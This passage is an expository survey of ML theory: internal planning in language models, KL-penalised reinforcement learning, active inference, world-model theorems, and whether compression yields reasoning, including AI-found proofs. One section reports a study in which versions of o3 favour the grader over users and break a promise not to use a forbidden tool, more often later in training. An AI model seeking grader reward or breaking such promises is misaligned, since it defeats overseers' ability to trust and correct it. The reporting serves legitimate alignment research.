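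The network's architecture influenced what it learned. Convolutions apply the same weights at every square, which makes it easy to spread marks across a board. A recurrent network without this spatial layout solved only 74% of levels and did not improve with extra thinking time. But the same architecture can implement many algorithms, and researchers had to study the trained network to find out which one it had learned.

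### Planning inside language models

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but it could still plan by choosing a later word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with rhyme. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", a model might write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose "rabbit" at the start and write towards it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and suppressing that representation changed the line.

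Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count an internal representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that has not yet appeared. Of the open Qwen-3 models they tested, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" before words like "accountant". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures, including in the middle-sized models.

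This is planning about two words ahead. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but rarely adapted the line to fit it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the model's internal state at that point with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, and most of the effect passed through five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, and the models kept relying on the rhyme word in the line above. The contrast between the models is clear, but the exact figure for Gemma is uncertain because the comparison used only five pairs of prompts and Gemma's rate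 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

These experiments concern planning inside the network, not the plans that language models write out as text when they work on long tasks. The results make it harder to argue that planning can be predicted from a training objective. All three models are transformers pretrained to predict the next token, yet Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme forward to the line break before it starts writing, and Llama-3.1-70B does not, though it has more than twice as many parameters.

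## Agency and the derivation of policies from rewards

Agency means acting over time in ways that bring about particular outcomes. A program that books a trip, notices that the airline has cancelled a flight and finds another has agency in this sense. Engineers usually specify the outcomes they want through a reward, a number that scores each result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the average reward.

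Average reward alone does not determine the form of a good policy. Adding one term to the objective gives an exact formula for the best policy, but not for the network that computes it.

### The best policy near a starting point

Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a language model that has already learned to imitate text. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that this starting model assigns to an answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the answer's reward. For an agent, $y$ can be a whole sequence of actions.

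If the only aim is to maximize average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so a model asked for a bedtime story would tell the same one every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

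The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta$. At the maximum it must have the same value for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one answer to another would raise $J$. So $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

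$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose there are two possible answers, with starting probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards 0 and 1. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. The factor for the second answer is $e^2$, or 7.39, so its weight becomes 2.22 while the first answer's stays at 0.7. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76.

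| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (0.7, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Formula (0.24, 0.76) | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Always the second answer | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With $\beta = 2$, the second answer would have a probability of only 41%, and with $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.9%. If the starting model never gives an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

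Once someone supplies the starting model, the reward and $\beta$, the objective completely determines the policy $\pi^*$, but it doesn't determine any layer of the network. For a language model, $Z$ sums over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so developers train an ordinary transformer to approximate $\pi^*$.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof that the updated distribution is the best policy. The objective $J$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, so it is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

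Filtering the starting model's answers also gives the same policy, without training. In the example above, if the starting model writes 1,000 answers, the filter keeps every answer with reward 1 and keeps each answer with reward 0 with probability $e^{-2}$, about 13.5%. This leaves all 300 rewarded answers and about 95 of the other 700, so 76% of the remaining answers are rewarded. An agent of this kind samples from what it has learned, conditioned on the result being good.

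The idea is older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives a general version in which an agent chooses a series of actions. This version matches exact Bayesian inference when the result of each action is certain. When results depend partly on chance, it matches variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted set of distributions.

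This restriction can change which action the policy favors. Suppose one action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6. The starting policy picks each half the time, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. Exact conditioning gives the gamble a probability of 92% because it puts most of the weight on the cases in which the gamble pays, as if the agent could choose whether it pays. The variational version keeps the odds of the gamble fixed and adjusts only the policy, so the gamble's probability is only 31%.

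*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) adds a qualification about agents that do not yet know how their environment works. For such an agent, an action with a poor expected reward may still be worth taking for what it reveals, but the simple formula does not account for this. The paper reinterprets an existing method, K-learning, as a modification that handles the problem.

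Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian reading explains why the usual recipe works in practice, because its success comes from minimising the divergence rather than maximising reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty damages a model's text, while a method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, does about as well as the usual recipe. The argument is strongest where variety matters, and weaker for an agent that has to repair a program, which loses less by always choosing the same correct repair.

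They also concede that their account gives little help in choosing training settings and doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, though, the formula approximately gives this relation, since the gain in reward and the square root of the divergence are then both proportional to $1/\beta$.

A more practical doubt comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping training early. A simplified model of training makes this unsurprising. Suppose the probability of each answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward:

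$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

After time $t$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. Stopping at time $t$ therefore gives exactly the same policy as a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. In the example, $t = 2$ again gives 0.24 and 0.76. Real networks depart from this because a step that makes one answer more likely also affects others.

### One quantity for perception and action

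Active inference is a more ambitious attempt to derive an agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it with colleagues from the free-energy principle, his proposal that living things act so as to keep their observations unsurprising. The central quantity is the variational free energy:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big) - \log p(o)$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $s$ is the hidden state of the world that produced it, $p$ is the agent's model, and $q$ is its current belief about $s$. The second term is large when the observation has low probability under the model.

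Perception lowers $F$ by changing the belief. Suppose a robot's model gives a closed box a 50% chance of holding a ball. When the robot shakes the box, the model predicts a rattle with probability 0.9 if there is a ball and 0.1 if there isn't. The box rattles. $F$ is 1.20 if the belief stays at 50%, and falls to its minimum of 0.69 if the belief moves to 90%, the value given by Bayes' rule.

To choose an action, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, which is low for plans it expects to bring preferred outcomes or teach it something. Shaking the box earns no reward, but it reveals what is inside, so the agent may do it first.

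In *AXIOM*, Heins and colleagues (2025) built a game-playing agent on this basis, without neural networks or gradient descent. The agent consists of four explicit probabilistic models. The first groups the screen's pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts the reward and the next motion from the player's action, the nearest other object and the distance to it.

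Each model is a mixture of components that each explain some of the data. AXIOM adds a component when a new observation fits none of the existing ones well. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions. This lets it learn from a few misses that the player always loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen.

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten simple games they designed, for 10,000 steps each. They compared it with BBF, which learns a policy without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM that ignores what it would learn from a plan.

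| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

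AXIOM beat both neural agents on six games, several by a wide margin. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the neural agents in every game, but they both had higher averages on Cross and Drive. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

People can also read AXIOM's model directly. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they move. The designers knew which part of the model assigned the types, so they could set it to use shape alone, and performance recovered.

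The results are weaker evidence for active inference itself. The information term is the main difference between expected free energy and ordinary reward, but the average score was higher without it in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Removing merging had a much larger effect in some games, lowering the score from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

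Much of the advantage probably comes from assumptions that fit the games. The screens show single-coloured objects that follow smooth paths and interact only occasionally, and AXIOM is built on the assumption that the world consists of such objects. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions rather than having the agent discover them. Minimising free energy determines how the agent updates the four models, but it doesn't explain why there are four or why they describe objects.

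### Objections to the free-energy principle

The best-known objection is that an agent trying to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model assigns a high probability to being fed would find starvation in the dark very surprising. This answers the objection, but it shifts the difficulty to the model, which now has to contain the animal's needs. AXIOM also treats reward as an outcome to which the agent assigns a high probability.

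With suitable preferences, almost any behaviour minimises free energy, so no behaviour could refute the free energy principle. Defenders often accept this and compare the principle to general principles in physics, which scientists test only through particular models. A good score for AXIOM therefore supports its account of moving objects much more than it supports the principle.

Another dispute is over whether everything can be derived from one quantity. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in 2021 that expected free energy is not simply the free energy of future observations. Extending the perceptual formula in the obvious way does not produce the information term, and they proposed a different objective that does. If they are right, a designer has to choose the objective for action separately from the one for perception.

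Ma and colleagues note that finding the shortest description of data by minimising a free energy is typically intractable. This is one reason they prefer the coding rate, which has a simple formula. Practitioners of active inference deal with this problem by using approximations. AXIOM, for instance, treats the objects' states and the model's parameters as independent when it updates its beliefs, and uses distributions that keep the update calculations short.

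### When an agent must have a world model

AXIOM has a world model because its designers gave it one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned one even if nobody built it in. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.
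- Goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- The agent follows a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query the agent can then recover each transition probability $P$ from its choices, with an error of at most

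$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two opposite goals. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and its first action must show which goal it chose. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If we vary the threshold and the agent's choice switches as it passes 30, we can infer that the lever works about 30% of the time without pulling it ourselves.

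For a probability of one half and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 with goals of 10 steps, 0.07 with 100 steps and 0.02 with 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for short tasks, and it is also weak for rare events. At 100 steps, the error bound for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is almost five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may have almost no information about a rare accident.

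Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can act perfectly without having learned any transition probabilities. In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only partially.

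The derivations of ReduNet and CRATE explain a network's form but leave most of its learned content open, whereas this theorem predicts learned content from ability alone, for a network of any form. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A planner running value iteration and a network that spreads marks across a board, as the Sokoban network did, would both satisfy the theorem if each could pursue enough different goals.

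### Rewards that agree in training

In the theorem, someone gives the agent its goal. Reinforcement learning instead supplies rewards on a limited set of cases, and different goals can fit all of those rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end are equal in every case that training covers. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting policy that goes each way half the time, the formula gives an 88% chance of going right under either reward. If the coin is then moved to the left, the chance of going left is 88% under the reward for reaching the coin and 12% under the reward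 for reaching the right-hand end.

We can't predict from the formula which of these the trained agent will do, because the formula gives the best policy for each situation separately, and training never applied a reward in the new situation. What the agent does there depends on how the network generalises.

Language models present a similar ambiguity. During training, an automatic process called the grader scores their answers, and a model may learn to do what its users and developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. These two dispositions are indistinguishable when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call the second one reward-seeking, and they measured it by changing what a model believed about the grader.

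The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy with the preferences swapped, then compared the code that the two copies wrote. They needed to give the authorities opposing preferences because, in early tests with a single authority, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

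As a check, they trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three tests, it rated a model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader.

They applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority it conflicted with in the documents. Results changed little for conflicts between the other authorities. The trend was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

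A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Two versions of o3 broke the promise at these rates:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only under that condition would have suggested that training had improved it.

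These results are for unfinished versions of one model, and the invented documents may have shifted behaviour in ways the researchers did not intend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, because the two training runs differ.

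### Which traits training spreads

The simplified model of training gives a first answer. Group the possible behaviours by whether they have some trait, and let $p$ be the trait's share of the total probability. Adding up the growth rates gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of behaviour with and without the trait. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, for the spread of a type within a population.

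If the grader is always right, reward-seeking and intended behaviour earn the same reward, and training doesn't change their relative shares. Now suppose the grader is wrong on one task in ten, and only reward-seeking earns the point on those tasks. A model that starts with a 1% share of reward-seeking reaches 50% after about 46 units of time, 23 times as long as training in the two-answer example. A small flaw in the grader can therefore make reward-seeking the dominant behaviour if training runs for long enough.

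A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. If a model's better programs happen to have longer comments, long comments become more common even though they don't affect the grade.

A trait's starting share also matters because growth is proportional to it. With the same reward advantage, a trait with a 10% share initially gains about nine times as fast as one with a 1% share. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect and uses it to argue that a model's traits deserve attention before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

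Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace qualitative arguments about such pressures with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes how much each training pressure changes the rate of a trait. The researchers report confirming it experimentally in several reinforcement learning setups. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

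A calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose that in each environment a local habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that both earn full reward. Ten units of training in a single environment strengthen both equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the same ten units are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit gets one unit of reinforcement and reward-seeking gets ten, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. Reward-seeking then grows by a factor of $e^9$, about 8,100, relative to each habit, and ends up about eight times as common.

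The growth equation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes a term for every pair of responses, which measures how much reinforcing one changes the probability of the other. The size of this effect depends on the network. The equation also includes random noise from the choice of training examples. In the simplified model, each behaviour becomes more or less common according to its own reward, but in a real network a behaviour may become more common because it shares weights with another that receives more reward.

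Neither equation predicts which traits a model will have in the first place. Developers also have to measure how common each trait is at the start and how much reward it earns, and both can change as the model learns. From these measurements, developers can use the theory to estimate which traits will spread during that training run. However, a trait that did not affect reward in training may still matter a great deal afterwards.

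## Whether compression is enough for reasoning and discovery

Language models learn to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, and prediction is closely related to compression. If compression alone could produce reasoning and scientific discovery, the principle of parsimony might cover far more than perception and memory. Buchanan and colleagues doubt that compression is enough in the last chapter of their textbook, but they leave the question open.

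They describe a large pre-trained model as a prior distribution $p(x)$ over its training data. Given a new observation $y$, such as a user's question, the model samples from the posterior $p(x \mid y)$. They call this inductive inference because it generalises from examples. Deduction derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are. In their view, mathematics and formal logic let people go beyond summarising observations, and they see no comparable step in current deep networks.

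They ask whether compression differs from abstraction, and memorising from understanding. For example, a model may produce many correct proofs by contradiction because it understands logical consistency, or because it has memorised how such proofs usually go. They also point out that "consistency" has two meanings. In a closed loop, it means the decoded data match the original data. In mathematics, it means a set of axioms never leads to a contradiction, which no amount of data matching can establish.

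### Four levels and three tests

Buchanan and colleagues propose four levels of intelligence, with a test for moving from each level to the next:

| Level | What the system can do | Test for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn the distribution of some data and generate more like it | None |
| 2 | Keep learning on its own and correct its knowledge from new experience | Wiener test |
| 3 | Understand and create abstract concepts, and apply them deductively | Turing test |
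| 4 | Form hypotheses or conjectures, then verify or falsify them | Popper test |

The three tests are named after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, Alan Turing, and the philosopher of science Karl Popper. This Turing test differs from the original, in which a person judges a conversation. Buchanan and colleagues want a certified body to run all three tests under a scientific protocol, but they do not provide one, so it is hard to tell whether a given system passes.

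Their example of a weakness is out of date. They write that leading language models still struggle with whether 3.11 is larger or smaller than 3.9, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some models had already overcome such errors, through targeted engineering or by checking their own answers. The mistake may have come from software version numbers, where 3.11 follows 3.9, so the training text contains both orders.

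### The argument that compression does not suffice

The chapter contains the parts of an argument in three steps:

1. Nobody can read causal relations off a distribution alone.
2. Deduction is not a form of Bayesian induction.
3. A system that only compresses data learns a distribution and infers inductively, so causal reasoning and deduction need another principle.

Buchanan and colleagues state the claim about causes outright, but they put the conclusion as a question.

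A barometer illustrates the claim about causes. Suppose it reads low on 30% of days, and a storm follows on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. One theory is that the needle causes storms, and another is that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Both theories fit the record equally well, so they compress it equally well. But if someone holds the needle down, the first theory predicts a storm 80% of the time and the second 31%, the average over all days. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the effects of interventions.

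Observation is sometimes enough if one also knows which variables can affect which, but that knowledge is an added assumption. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) studies such cases.

The claim about causes is therefore sound, but the limitation comes from the data rather than the compression objective. Suppose the record also includes days when someone moved the needle. If someone held it down and no storm came, encoding that outcome would take 2.3 bits under the needle theory and 0.5 under the pressure theory, so a good compressor would soon favour air pressure. Written text contains many reports of experiments, and an agent can run its own.

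The difference between induction and deduction is also real. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39. After forty successes, a standard Bayesian estimate puts the chance of another at 98%, but $n = 40$ gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. By contrast, we can be certain that $n^2 + n$ is always even, because it equals $n(n+1)$ and one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

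However, this difference concerns what justifies a conclusion, and it doesn't prevent a system trained on examples from learning to deduce. The Sokoban network learned a planning procedure that nobody had built in, and a network that predicts proofs may similarly learn rules of inference because they help it predict the next line. The validity of a proof also doesn't depend on how someone found it.

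Both premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false. A similar argument about self-reference has already failed. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls learning from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that self-reference would be central to building AI. Developers never had to build in self-reference, yet current models discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do.

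### The case that prediction includes reasoning

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains why a good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding connects the two by representing a text as an interval between 0 and 1. Suppose a model always gives the letter A a probability of ¾ and B a probability of ¼. To encode "AB", the method keeps the lower three quarters of the interval for A, then the top quarter of what remains for B, which leaves 0.5625 to 0.75. Three binary digits, 101, are enough to identify a part of that interval. In general, a text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits.

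The usual training loss for language models is the average of this quantity, up to a constant factor. Pretraining therefore minimises the length of the compressed text directly, although developers rarely use the models as compressors.

Ray Solomonoff took the idea to its limit in the 1960s by combining all possible predictors:

$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x)$$

Here $q$ runs over every predictor that one can write as a program, $q(x)$ is the probability it gives to the sequence $x$, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs therefore get more weight. Since the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms,

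$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

Suppose a 10,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly. The mixture then needs at most 10,000 bits to encode the sequence, however long it is. Each time the mixture gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, encoding that symbol takes at least one bit, so this can happen at most 10,000 times.

The programs in the mixture include physics simulators and theorem provers. If a text lists mathematical statements with correct verdicts, and some program can compute the verdicts, the mixture will eventually predict them almost perfectly. In this sense, ideal prediction includes deduction. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the paper by Delétang and colleagues, extended the mixture to an agent called AIXI. Its sequence includes its own actions, so it can learn from interventions as well as observations.

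Nobody can compute this mixture, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce an output. The guarantee doesn't limit how much computation a prediction takes, and it covers only the sequence that occurs. For example, if the data include only undisturbed barometers, the mixture isn't guaranteed to predict what happens when someone moves the needle.

The argument also supports a different kind of compression from the one used in the white-box derivations. A short program can generate a million digits of pi, but the coding rate depends only on how far vectors spread, so it would be about the same for those digits as for random ones. Even if ideal compression includes reasoning, rate reduction may not.

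Real language models fall somewhere between the two. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%, respectively. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs and recordings larger, so the ability to compress data other than text seems to come from training on a wider range of text, size, or both.

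These figures exclude the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but storing the model takes another 14 gigabytes, which raises the figure to 1,409%. This comparison is harsh because one model can compress any number of files, but it shows that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a short total description.

Classical information theory also has a problem with deduction. A theorem follows from its axioms, so someone with unlimited computing power learns nothing new from a proof. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses this apparent paradox and proposes epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Abstraction might be compression for such an observer, who has to save computation as well as bits. This is a promising way to make the book's question precise,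 but coding rate and training loss do not measure computation.

### A counterexample and a proof

In July 2026, an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of $n$ complex numbers into another such list using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture held that the map must then be reversible everywhere. Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, found this counterexample in three dimensions:

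$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can confirm this with school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

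The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Well over a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number one can choose. He then gives a geometric explanation that people found afterwards. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. The counterexample comes from this multiplication, which is why three different inputs can give the same output.

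This example shows how abstraction differs from simple compression. The explanation gives a reason for most of a thousand coincidences, and mathematicians can reuse that reason elsewhere. But it doesn't shorten the description of the map, because it is much longer than the formula for $F$, which fits on three lines. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

Four months later, AI produced a proof of a much deeper result. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger matrices too, the permanent has the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 matrix in a few thousand operations, while adding up the permanent term by term takes more than $10^{18}$ operations. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only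 additions and multiplications could compute the permanent efficiently, which is written VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c$, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of $n$. Both proofs passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. According to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

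Anthropic's proof combines known ideas in a new way. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof splits the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. It uses almost none of the algebraic geometry that a leading research programme had relied on.

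The models cannot have memorised these answers, because nobody knew them. They may have memorised patterns of argument, but if so, those patterns were enough to produce a correct new proof that solved a problem open for more than four decades. Whether or not this counts as understanding, there is no longer serious doubt that current models can apply abstract rules deductively, at least in mathematics.

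The results also show that a system can do work at the book's higher levels without meeting the requirements of a lower one. Proving a theorem is level 3 work, and refuting the Jacobian conjecture is half of level 4. But a model with fixed weights does not keep learning from experience as level 2 requires, except through its input or saved notes. The results do not demonstrate the other half of level 4, forming conjectures, because people had supplied the conjecture in both cases.

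OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems in October, but the model had solved under 10% of the problems it received, as Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026). In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that AI won't invent by itself the new techniques needed for P versus NP, the most famous problem in the field. But he also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all.

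### Rewards and proof checkers

These results don't establish that compression is enough, because developers also train models after pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now standard for mathematical reasoning. A grader compares the model's answer with a known one, runs software tests or uses a proof checker. This trains the model to give correct answers rather than to assign existing text a high probability.

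How much of a model's reasoning ability can be credited to compression depends on what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. Some researchers think it mainly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so a higher success rate on a single attempt does not require a new ability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites a method by Karan and Du that changes only how answers are sampled from the pretrained model. The method raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a power of 4 changes the probabilities of two answers from 60% and 40% to 84% and 16%. On a set of competition problems, the method came close to the results of reinforcement learning without any further training.

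*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities by improving small steps until long chains of them become possible. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Whether this is a new ability or a stronger old one depends partly on definitions, but on a research problem the higher success rate may determine whether the model ever finds a proof.

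Buchanan and colleagues describe current AI as inductive, except for systems with built-in deduction. That exception could cover a model that uses Lean while it works, but the built-in deduction would not explain much of the achievement. A 100-step proof with ten options at each step has $10^{100}$ possible versions, too many to search by checking complete proofs one at a time. Something has to propose a promising version, and here a trained network did. Lean's error messages can help the network correct mistakes. The Jacobian counterexample depends even less on built-in deduction, since people can check it by hand.

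### Imitation compared with reward

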